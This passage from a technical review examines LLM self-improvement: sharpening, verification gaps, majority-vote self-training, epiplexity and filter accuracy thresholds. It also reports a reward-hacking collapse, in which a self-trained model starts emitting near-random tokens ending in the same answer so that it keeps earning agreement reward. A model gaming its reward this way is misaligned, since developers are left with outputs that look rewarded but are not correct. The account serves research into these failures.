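$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the most probable output for prompt $x$. If that output has a probability of 0.40 on every prompt, the coefficient is 2.5, and if it has a probability of one in a million, the coefficient is a million. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples outputs and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$. It also grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of prompts on which the method may fail. Best-of-$N$ fine-tuning comes close to this limit. Choosing the number of samples separately for each prompt improves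 the second factor to $1/\epsilon$, and reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual outputs can escape the dependence on coverage in some simplified models.

The coverage condition concerns the model's most probable output, whether or not that output is correct. A developer can use the condition to predict when sharpening will succeed at finding probable text, but experiments are needed to test whether that text is also correct.

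Huang and colleagues first tested whether models could improve on their own judgement without any training. For seven models and six tasks, they drew 50 outputs per question and returned the one the model assigned the highest probability. This beat a single random sample in every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding in only some combinations, but on at least one task for every model. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples. Choosing by log-probability per token or by majority vote generally produced larger gains.

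More samples sometimes made the results worse. Llama-3.2-3B was too weak on some tasks for its probabilities to be a useful guide. On GSM8K, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's most probable outputs were short and left out the working, and they were more often wrong.

They then fine-tuned two models on the selected outputs:

| Model | Task | Lift in accuracy over greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH (harder mathematics problems) | 19.2% |
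| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (true-or-false logic questions) | 12.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% |

The Mistral figure has a margin of 5.6 either way, and that model spent about 90% of its training recovering from an initial drop. The researchers also picked combinations that had looked promising in the tests without training, and they report the best checkpoint of each run. So the table shows that training can give a single sample the benefit of 50, but a developer should expect less on a task chosen at random.

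### The generation-verification gap

A model can also judge an answer by reading it and giving it a mark. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this kind of judgement is worth. Let $J(f)$ be the average score of a generator $f$. A verifier $g$ assigns marks to the generator's outputs, and a weighting rule turns those marks into a new distribution $f[w(\hat u_g)]$, for example by discarding every output below a threshold. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in score:

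$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

In a self-improvement loop, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose 40 of its 100 answers to a question are right, and it accepts 30 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 30 / 50, or 60%, compared with 40% among all answers, so the gap is 20 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the distance between the original accuracy and 100%. In this example, the relative gap is 20 / 60, or 0.33.

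Both quantities describe the filtered answers before any training, which matters because training can raise accuracy for unrelated reasons. When Song and colleagues trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 models on the models' own filtered GSM8K answers, accuracy rose by more than the gap could explain, because the models had also learned to write answers in the format the marking program expected. Comparing accuracy before and after training would have overstated how much the models' judgement contributed.

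Across several families of base models, with 128 answers per question, the smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics under nearly all verification methods. When models explained their reasoning and scored answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute. The absolute gap did not, partly because stronger models make fewer errors and the remaining ones are harder to spot. When separate models generated and verified the answers, the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator, which fits this explanation.

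The task matters at least as much as the size of the model, as the results for Qwen2 models show:

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions, accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Trivia questions, gap | 0.0 points | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4×4 sudoku, accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| 4×4 sudoku, gap | 0.0 points | −0.1 | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues expected the trivia result, because checking a factual answer seems to require the same fact as giving it. The sudoku result surprised them, because anyone who can read the rules can check a completed grid, yet only the largest models could use such checks to improve their answers. They suggest, after the fact, that models see plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but few checked sudokus. A task that is easy to verify in theory therefore doesn't help a self-improvement loop unless the particular model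 can verify it.

Several weak checks by the same model can work better than one. On Qwen2's 72-billion-parameter model, the best single checking method had a gap of 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three methods raised it to 3.7. Different instructions draw out different parts of what the model knows, so combining the checks improves accuracy without adding information from outside the model.

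The gain does not last over repeated rounds. On GSM8K, the gap nearly closed within two or three rounds for all Qwen1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the simplest check, which uses the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct", the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was almost gone after one round. A filter needs a mixture of good and bad answers, and each round makes the answers more alike. Song and colleagues found that pass@k fell over the rounds when k was large, which suggests that the models had settled on wrong answers to some questions.

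### An equation for the plateau

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict where such a loop will level off. They write $U_s$ for the model's average uncertainty about an output it has just sampled, measured as negative log-probability. $U_v$ is the same measure for the output it selects from several by its own judgement. Lower values are better, and the gap is $G=U_s-U_v$. The assumption is that this gap drives all improvement:

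$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,\qquad E\approx kG-b$$

Time $t$ is in epochs, or rounds of training. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly the solver and the verifier improve, with $\alpha$ the larger, and $k$ and $b$ describe how the driving force depends on the gap. The solver closes in on the verifier, the force weakens, and both curves flatten exponentially:

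$$U_s(t)\approx \frac{\alpha\delta}{\alpha-\beta}\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t}+U_{s,\infty},\qquad U_{s,\infty}=U_{s,0}-\frac{\alpha\delta}{\alpha-\beta}$$

where $\delta=U_{s,0}-U_{v,0}-b/k$ is the part of the initial gap that training can close. With $\alpha=3$, $\beta=1$, $b=0$ and starting values of 1.0 for the solver and 0.7 for the verifier, $\delta$ is 0.3. The solver's uncertainty falls by 0.45 and the verifier's by 0.15, and they meet at 0.55. A developer could fit the constants to the first few epochs and estimate the plateau before paying for the rest.

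In ten epochs of training on GSM8K and MATH, exponential curves fitted the uncertainties of the model Phi-4-mini well, explaining over 90% of the variation. This is only modest support for the theory, because many processes that slow down look exponential over ten steps, and the procedure selects outputs partly for their low uncertainty, which nearly guarantees a positive gap. Low uncertainty also doesn't mean an answer is correct. In the example with a strong rival at 0.45, sharpening makes the model increasingly certain of the wrong answer. Strangely, the equations also imply that a solver that starts out worse can end up better. If the verifier still starts at 0.7 but the solver starts at 1.2 instead of 1.0, the plateau drops from 0.55 to 0.45. The equations are useful for describing how a given run slows down, but less useful for choosing a starting model.

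Sun and colleagues also use it to ask when a developer with a limited supply of outside data should add it. For some prompts, they replaced the model's own selected answer with one from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. The equations predict that only the total amount matters. Accuracy on the training problems was as follows:

| | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
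|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3% | 73.4% | 36.0% | 63.1% |
| Own answers only | 45.1% | 88.5% | 49.2% | 88.7% |
| Outside data in the first epoch | 46.3% | 88.5% | 53.5% | 88.3% |
| Spread over all epochs | 46.6% | 88.4% | 52.7% | 88.2% |
| In the eighth epoch | 45.8% | 88.9% | 51.3% | 87.2% |

Sun and colleagues' conclusion that timing makes little difference fits Phi-4-mini but not Llama, which gained 4.3 points on MATH from early data and only 2.2 from late data. The difference between the two tasks is clearer, and it matches how far DeepSeek-V3 outperforms the students. Its answers helped on MATH, where it scores about 60%, well above both students. They had no effect or did slight harm on GSM8K, where it scores about 91% and the students could already reach nearly 89% alone.

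### Majority votes as rewards

A model can produce its own answer key for problems with numerical answers by taking a vote among its attempts. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) built a reinforcement learning loop on this idea in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and every solution that ends in the most common answer gets a reward of 1. The next update uses votes from the updated model. Zuo and colleagues (2025) independently proposed a similar method, test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without labels.

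Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. With each training set, the self-training loop roughly doubled the base model's accuracy at its peak. For the MATH problems and a set of past competition papers, peak accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true answers. For DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy kept pace with training on true answers at first and reached about 75% of what that training eventually achieved.

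After about 400 to 600 training steps on DAPO, accuracy on the test problems began to fall, while the reward from the model's own votes suddenly jumped. The model had started answering almost every question with a string of more or less random tokens followed by the same final answer. Training on MATH for more than two epochs had a similar result.

This goes further than the entrenched error in the five-answer example, where each problem keeps its own most common answer. The reward measures only agreement, so a model that answers "1" to every problem earns full reward. Each round's votes come from the model being trained, so its mistakes change the answer key. Shafayat and colleagues found that they could prevent this by taking all the votes from the base model before training began. Training then remained stable and performed about as well, because an answer of "1" earned a reward only on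 problems where the base model had voted for 1.

Two other remedies worked. A held-out set of 1% of the DAPO problems, with true answers, was enough to identify a good point to stop training, although this brings in a little outside information. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, and performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole set. Identifying the easy problems by the size of the majority worked about as well as using true answers. The researchers argue that hard problems make the model more likely to stop trying to solve them and just produce answers that agree. Easy problems may also help simply because large majorities are more often right.

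Training on the test questions gave a noticeable but limited gain over a majority vote by the base model. Accuracy did not collapse on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. With so few problems, the model's sampled answers to each one soon all matched, which made every advantage zero and stopped the learning.

### Training on text that nobody asked for

Majority voting still depends on problems that people wrote. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the problems as well. They gave base models only the beginning-of-text marker, collected about 5 million tokens of output, and fine-tuned on it without judging its quality.

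The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Its gains on two multiple-choice reasoning tests lasted through 40 epochs, but the largest jump on GSM8K soon fell back towards the starting score. An equal amount of ordinary human text did not produce the gains in mathematics and programming. LLaMA-3.2-1B benefited much less from the same procedure. It improved slightly on multiple-choice comprehension, where human text often worked as well, but it did not improve in mathematics and became substantially worse at programming.

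How useful the text was depended on which model wrote it and which model learned from it. The small Qwen2.5 model learned best from its own text, followed by text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with a different training recipe, helped less, and text from LLaMA-3.2-1B often did harm. The LLaMA student gained no more from the Qwen text than from LLaMA's own, so the Qwen text was not simply better. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that self-generated text helps only when it is compatible with the student, and that compatibility is a property of the pair of models rather than of the text.

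They ruled out some simpler explanations. Samples that resembled GSM8K questions worked no better than samples that didn't. The student also assigned almost the same low probability, on average, to its own text and LLaMA's text, yet only one of them helped. But they did not measure compatibility, for instance by comparing the weight changes that different texts produce. For now, "compatibility" is only a name for the pattern, and a developer cannot use it to predict which text will work.

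Sharpening does not explain the result well either. The training text behind the GSM8K jump was sampled at a temperature of 1.25, which flattens the model's probabilities. If the five answers in the earlier example were single tokens, this temperature would lower the right answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.35. At a temperature of 1, the samples already follow the model's own distribution, so the first update should on average change nothing. Nobody has shown what in the training helps the Qwen model.

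The finding also complicates the majority-vote results. Alemohammad and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who found that even random or incorrect rewards produced large gains in Qwen2.5-Math models, but not in LLaMA or OLMo models. Shafayat and colleagues ran all their experiments on a Qwen2.5-Math model, so some of the early improvement they saw may have depended little on whether the votes were correct. Repeating the experiments with other model families would help show how much of the improvement this explains.

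### Access to knowledge and new knowledge

A higher test score does not necessarily mean that a model has gained knowledge. Alemohammad and colleagues measured both recall and test accuracy in Pythia models, whose pre-training data are public. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of passages from that data and counted how many passages it could continue word for word. After Pythia-6.9B had trained on its own unprompted text, the number of ordinary prose passages it could recite fell from about 540 to 34, while its accuracy on a science reasoning test rose by about 2.5 points. The score therefore cannot be a measure of how much the model contains, since it rose as the model lost access to some of what it had stored.

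Conversely, a model can hold a fact it cannot state. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. In every model family, the models learned to confirm the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answer collapsed, while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly.

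This qualifies the trivia result of Song and colleagues. A gap exists on factual questions, but mainly for facts that a model has seen too few times to recall or has partly forgotten. Davidson and colleagues found signs of it in much larger commercial models. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When judging scores it was shown, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, about 87% of the answers it accepted would be correct. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores, and a model's own mistakes are the ones it finds most plausible. They did not test whether a loop could exploit the gap.

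The gains in the closed experiments are all consistent with better access to what the models already knew, and the data processing inequality rules out any other source. Some experiments were not fully closed, since people wrote the mathematics problems and several teams used true answers to choose settings or stopping points. These inputs could account for only a small part of what the models would have needed to learn. The improvement on MATH with DeepSeek-V3's answers is the most likely to reflect added knowledge, which would have come from DeepSeek-V3.

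A model's own judgement is unreliable for some facts. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did worst on winning lottery numbers, which few documents repeat, and could neither state nor recognise the numbers for some years. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A loop that filtered answers using this judgement would accept both, and only a source outside the model could establish which was current.

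## Can computation alone produce something new to learn?

The rules of chess fit on a page, but reading them isn't enough to play well. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, reached a superhuman level with only the rules and a great deal of computation. If a self-improvement loop without outside information can only make better use of what it already has, then either AlphaZero had an outside source of information, or using existing information better can achieve far more than the gains from sharpening suggest.

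### From the rules of chess to strong play

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which had no human games, opening book or piece values to learn from. It used the rules to work out where each move leads, when a game has ended and who has won. The researchers also shaped the network's inputs and outputs to fit the board, set the amount of random exploration according to the typical number of legal moves, and counted very long games as draws.

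Training starts from a network with random weights $\theta$. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result. Before each move, a search guided by these outputs runs 800 simulations of how play might continue. The moves it explores most often get the highest probabilities in a new distribution, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The result of the game, $z$, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

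$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term moves the estimate towards the real result, the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The network learns to predict immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from those better predictions.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it. During training, it also discovered the 12 most popular human openings and played each frequently. What it learned was specific to chess. Silver and colleagues trained separate networks for Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

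A win, draw or loss carries at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so 44 million results could carry up to 70 million bits. But all of them followed from the rules and some random numbers, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules at only a few hundred bytes, or a few thousand bits. The rules also determine the best move in every position, which a short program could find by following every line of play to the end, a method called minimax. An observer with unlimited computation would therefore learn nothing about chess from the 44 million games.

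AlphaZero did have an outside source, but it was tiny compared with the network AlphaZero produced, which has tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues argue that Shannon information cannot explain the difference because it assumes an observer with unlimited computation, whereas no real computer can follow every line of play in chess.

### Information for a learner with limited time

One way to describe a dataset is to write a program that predicts it, then list the corrections its predictions need. Finzi and colleagues consider all programs that run within a time limit $T$ and choose the one that makes the whole description of the data $X$ shortest:

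$$P^*=\underset{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\;\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average length of the corrections. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, $S_T(X)$, which measures the structure that a learner with this time limit can extract and might reuse elsewhere. The average length of the corrections to that program is the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)$, which measures what still looks random to that learner.

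Suppose a simple rule, applied many times to a known starting state, produces 10,000 bits of data. A learner might choose among four programs:

| Program | Length | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin toss | 50 bits | 10,000 bits | 10,050 bits |
| Use the common patterns | 900 | 4,000 | 4,900 |
| Use the rare patterns as well | 3,000 | 3,500 | 6,500 |
| Apply the rule exactly (slow) | 200 | 0 | 200 |

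If the learner has too little time to apply the rule exactly, its best choice is the program with the common patterns, because adding the rare ones would take another 2,100 bits of program and save only 500 bits of corrections. The epiplexity is then 900 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 4,000 bits. With enough time to apply the rule, the epiplexity drops to 200 bits and nothing looks random any more. The Shannon entropy is zero in both cases, because the starting state and the rule determine all the data.

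Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe what a network has learned. Their simpler estimate adds up how far the loss (the prediction error in bits) exceeds its final value at each point in training. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the excess averages 1 bit per token and the estimate is a million bits. The estimate is near zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and low for very simple data, because the loss falls almost immediately.

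This estimate is not rigorous, since it subtracts one upper bound from another. The stricter method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them at every step. That sum is close to the length of an actual code from which someone could rebuild the student. The stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two rank datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither gives a low-compute signal for each batch of training data, which is a reason not to treat epiplexity as a ready-made training reward.

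### Three paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues apply these measures to three statements that are true of Shannon information but seem to conflict with practice. The first is that deterministic computation cannot create information, a case of the data processing inequality. Yet a pseudorandom generator can stretch a random seed of a few hundred bits into a million bits that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length. Its epiplexity is close to zero, however, so the generator creates apparent randomness but nothing to learn.

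They looked for structure in cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead:

| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
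|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Does not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run. A developer who generates data by computation therefore cannot judge the data's value by how much computation it took.

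The order of the data doesn't affect Shannon information either, so learning $x$ and then $y$ gives the same total as learning $y$ and then $x$. But order can matter a great deal to a learner with limited computing power. Multiplying the primes 101 and 113 gives 11,413, and recovering them from 11,413 takes only a little more work. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. A function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse is called a one-way function.

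Finzi and colleagues prove that some functions are harder for fast programs to predict in one direction than in the other. Their result covers one-way functions that match each input with exactly one output of the same length. A short program can predict the output from the input with certainty. The output also determines the input, so there is no Shannon uncertainty in either direction, but no fast program can guess the input from the output with more than a negligible chance of success. If that chance is one in a million, at least 20 bits of uncertainty remain on average. As the inputs get longer, the difference in uncertainty between the two directions exceeds any fixed multiple of the logarithm of their length. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

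This theorem concerns apparent randomness. To test whether the order of the data also affects structure, the researchers trained models on chess games from Lichess. Some models were given the moves and then the final board, which can be worked out by applying the moves in turn. Others were given the final board first and had to infer the moves that led to it. The board-first order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, except with small amounts of compute. After further training on new tasks, the board-first model did as well as the other on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

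Extra structure may explain that advantage, but practice with the format may also explain it. The judging task starts with a board, and only the board-first model had learned to predict anything from a board. It had no advantage on the puzzles, which were presented as sequences of moves.

The third statement is that a model can at best match the process that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues quote a murder mystery example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the culprit's name, a reader has to work it out from the clues, whereas the author may have picked the culprit first and written the clues to fit. Finzi and colleagues ran an experiment with the same structure, in which they applied rule 30 for four steps to 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the model. The generator only had to run the rule and delete some cells. The model learned to infer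 what it could about the missing cells, apparently by trying out the possibilities, and its epiplexity rose. The computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

Prediction can also require concepts that the generating rule does not contain. In cellular automata such as rule 54, some patterns travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A model with too little compute to apply the rule 64 times can still predict a good deal by learning these patterns, and its epiplexity rises as its compute budget grows. Beyond a certain budget, models that wrote out intermediate states gave a shorter description, probably because they applied the rule directly, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Similarly, AlphaZero's network is a long program that a real computer can run, while minimax is a short program that would take far too long to run.

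The evidence that computation can create apparent randomness is stronger than the evidence that it can create structure. Finzi and colleagues prove that computation can greatly increase time-bounded entropy. These experiments support, but do not prove, the conjecture that the best model can be larger than the generating program by more than any fixed amount. Finzi and colleagues do prove that data with high epiplexity exist, but the guaranteed epiplexity grows only with the logarithm of the data's size.

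### Problems that come with their answers

The difference between easy and hard directions gives developers a way to make training problems. Take the function $x^2\sin x$ and differentiate it, which needs only a few fixed rules:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,x^2\sin x = 2x\sin x + x^2\cos x$$

A program can differentiate a function and then ask a model to integrate the result. Integration is harder than differentiation because no equally simple set of rules works for every integral, but the program already knows the answer, since it started with the original function. Guillaume Lample and François Charton used this method in 2019 to train a model that solves integrals. But the choice of starting functions determines which problems appear, and those may not resemble the integrals that people need to solve.

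AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system from 2024, applied the idea to proofs. A deduction engine started from random diagrams and derived whatever followed from them. Suppose a diagram has a triangle with sides AB and AC of equal length, and D is the midpoint of BC. The engine can show that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal. This conclusion doesn't mention D, so a problem can leave D out, and the solver then has to think of adding it. A language model trained on many such examples learned to suggest extra points, which the engine used to try to complete the proof of a new problem.

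AlphaGeometry trained on 100 million synthetic examples and solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*. They found that a symbolic system with no learned component solved 21. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25 of the same 30 problems, and that choosing the points with hand-written rules raised this to 28. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they do not isolate the language model's contribution. Still, they suggest that the deduction engine was responsible for most of the solutions, and that the 25 solved problems are weak evidence of how much the model learned from the synthetic proofs.

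Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original AlphaGeometry. They improved the synthetic data, the language model, the search and the symbolic engine, and widened the range of problems the system could express, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the data.

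A problem can also be too hard to teach anything. If a function were truly one-way, problems that require inverting it would look like noise to the learner, even with all the answers supplied. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) conclude that a loop needs problems that are neither trivial nor seemingly random, and that this range shifts as the model improves. They extend the argument from one-way functions to tasks such as writing a poem, where setting the task takes less work than doing it. The theorem does not cover such tasks, because a poem's title is not the output of a function whose only possible input is that poem.

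### What computation cannot supply

Epiplexity depends on what a learner already has as well as on its time limit. In an example from *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a model can learn about market crises from simulated prices, but the epiplexity of those prices can fall sharply if the model also receives the simulator's code. High epiplexity also does not mean that the structure is useful for a particular task. When Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images, the text had the most epiplexity and the images the least. This fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks, but three datasets are too few to establish the link.

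Even unlimited computation cannot reveal a fact that a program's inputs don't determine. Suppose a metal rod may be 20.1 or 20.3 centimetres long, and nothing in the inputs depends on which it is. The program then produces the same output in both cases, so nobody can tell the rod's length from the output. For the same reason, computation alone cannot reveal yesterday's news or the winner of a particular chess tournament.

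A computer large enough to simulate the world could reproduce yesterday's events only if it started from the world's actual state, which someone would have to measure first. Finzi and colleagues remark that synthetic data could in principle replace all natural data if such a computer could reproduce the processes behind that data. But a simulation that started from an invented state could teach a model a lot about how events unfold without showing what happened in the real world.

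In Shannon's sense, then, a result is new only if the learner could not have derived it from what it already had, however long it computed. The length of the rod is new in this sense, but strong chess play is not once the rules are known. Epiplexity supports a weaker sense, in which structure is new if the learner could not have found it within its compute budget. AlphaZero's play is new in this weaker sense, and so is a proof that a language model could not have found unaided, even if the proof follows entirely from axioms the model can recite.

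## How accurate must the filter be?

A machine can check a formal proof almost without error, but most filters make mistakes. Tests miss bugs, answer checkers reject correct answers in an unexpected format, and judge models accept solutions that only look sound. Two theoretical results on how many mistakes a loop can tolerate seem to conflict. Suppose a filter accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and 80% of a model's outputs are wrong. Training on the accepted outputs fails according to one result but succeeds according to the other.

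The number of bits a filter conveys does not show whether it is accurate enough. A checker that is always wrong conveys a full bit about a fifty-fifty question, because anyone who knows this can reverse its verdict. But a loop that trains on the answers this checker accepts will train only on wrong answers.

### A threshold for training on filtered data

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyse a single round of training. A generator gives each example one of two labels and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. A filter keeps each correctly labelled example with probability $\phi$ and each wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$, so $\phi$ is its true-positive rate and $\psi$ its false-positive rate. A new model then learns from the examples that remain. With unlimited data, the new model reaches 100% accuracy if

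$$p < p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and 0% if $p$ is above this threshold. At 0%, it has learned the exact opposite of the true labels.

The threshold is where wrong labels start to outnumber right ones among the examples the filter keeps. Of all examples, the filter keeps a share $(1-p)\phi$ with right labels and a share $p\psi$ with wrong labels. Right labels are in the majority when $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, and solving for $p$ gives the formula. The new model is a simple classifier that draws one boundary between the classes. With unlimited data it averages over conflicting labels and follows the majority.

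The threshold error rate is 50% with no filter and 100% with a perfect one. It depends only on the ratio of $\psi$ to $\phi$. A filter that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones has a threshold of 75%. A filter that keeps 9% and 3% has the same threshold, but needs ten times as much raw output to fill the same training set.

Real datasets are finite, so Feng and colleagues also ran simulations. Filters with a higher $p_\star$ consistently gave better models. With the weakest filter, however, a model trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than models trained on more, perhaps because a model trained on more data also learns the filter's mistakes more precisely.

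### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of a five-by-five matrix, which a standard program can calculate exactly. They trained a generator on 200,000 examples, and about 20% of its predictions were within 1% of the true values. The generator then labelled up to 10 million new matrices. The filter kept every prediction within 1% and a chosen share of the others, and the researchers trained a new transformer on the predictions it kept.

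Without a filter, the new model did worse than the generator, even with 50 times as much data. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model began to beat the generator at a $p_\star$ of around 0.65, where the filter lets through 54% of wrong predictions.

The researchers describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem requires. But a generator that is right 20% of the time has an error rate of 80%, and the theorem then requires a filter that lets through less than 25% of wrong answers. The real task worked with a less accurate filter than the theorem requires, probably because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, whereas with two labels every error is the same wrong answer.

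The other experiment used news summaries. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. It then summarised all the articles, and they compared several ways of selecting summaries for a new round of fine-tuning:

| Selection method | Result |
|---|---|
| Most words in common with the professional summary | Best; the top eighth alone beat training on every professional summary |
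| Highest probability according to Llama-2 itself | Better than the generator |
| Highest probability according to a fine-tuned Llama-3 | About the same as random selection |
| Random | Worse than the generator with equal data, nearly equal with more |

Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was worse than Llama-2 at choosing among Llama-2's summaries. The measured values of $p_\star$ matched this ranking of the two models as filters. Feng and colleagues explain that a filter's error rates depend on how its judgements relate to both the truth and the particular generator's output. Llama-3's probabilities were less related to the differences among Llama-2's summaries, while Llama-2 tended to pick examples that were easy to learn from. A developer has to measure a filter on the outputs it will judge, because the filter's own score on the task is a poor guide to how well it will choose.

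Most of the articles were new to the generator, and Feng and colleagues attribute Llama-2's gain to this wider choice. The gain therefore does not show that a closed loop can gain information. In the eigenvalue task, where the model could only choose among its own answers to the same matrix, self-selection did not help.

### Reinforcement learning and the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study the same question for group-normalised reinforcement learning. Take a single problem that the model gets wrong with probability $p$. Youden's J is the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, or $J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$. The average reward is

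$$q=\mathrm{TPR}\,(1-p)+\mathrm{FPR}\,p=\mathrm{TPR}-Jp$$

and its standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts $q$ from each reward and divides by $\sigma$, which gives these average advantages:

$$\text{right answers: } \frac{\mathrm{TPR}-q}{\sigma}=\frac{Jp}{\sigma},\qquad \text{wrong answers: } \frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sigma}=-\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

The difference is $J/\sigma$. The model's weights control the log-odds of a wrong answer, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With learning rate $\eta$, the policy gradient changes $z$ at the rate $-\eta\,p(1-p)J/\sigma$, and each small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives

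$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Apart from $J$ and the minus sign, everything on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether errors grow or shrink. Errors die out if $J$ is above zero, stay level on average if it is zero, and take over if it is below zero. The size of $J$ affects only the speed, hence the phrase "rate, not fate". At $p=1$, where every attempt fails, the equation gives no change, which is the familiar stall.

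For the filter in the opening example, J is 0.6. When 80% of answers are wrong, $J/\sigma$ is 1.22, compared with 2.5 for a perfect verifier, so learning is about half as fast.

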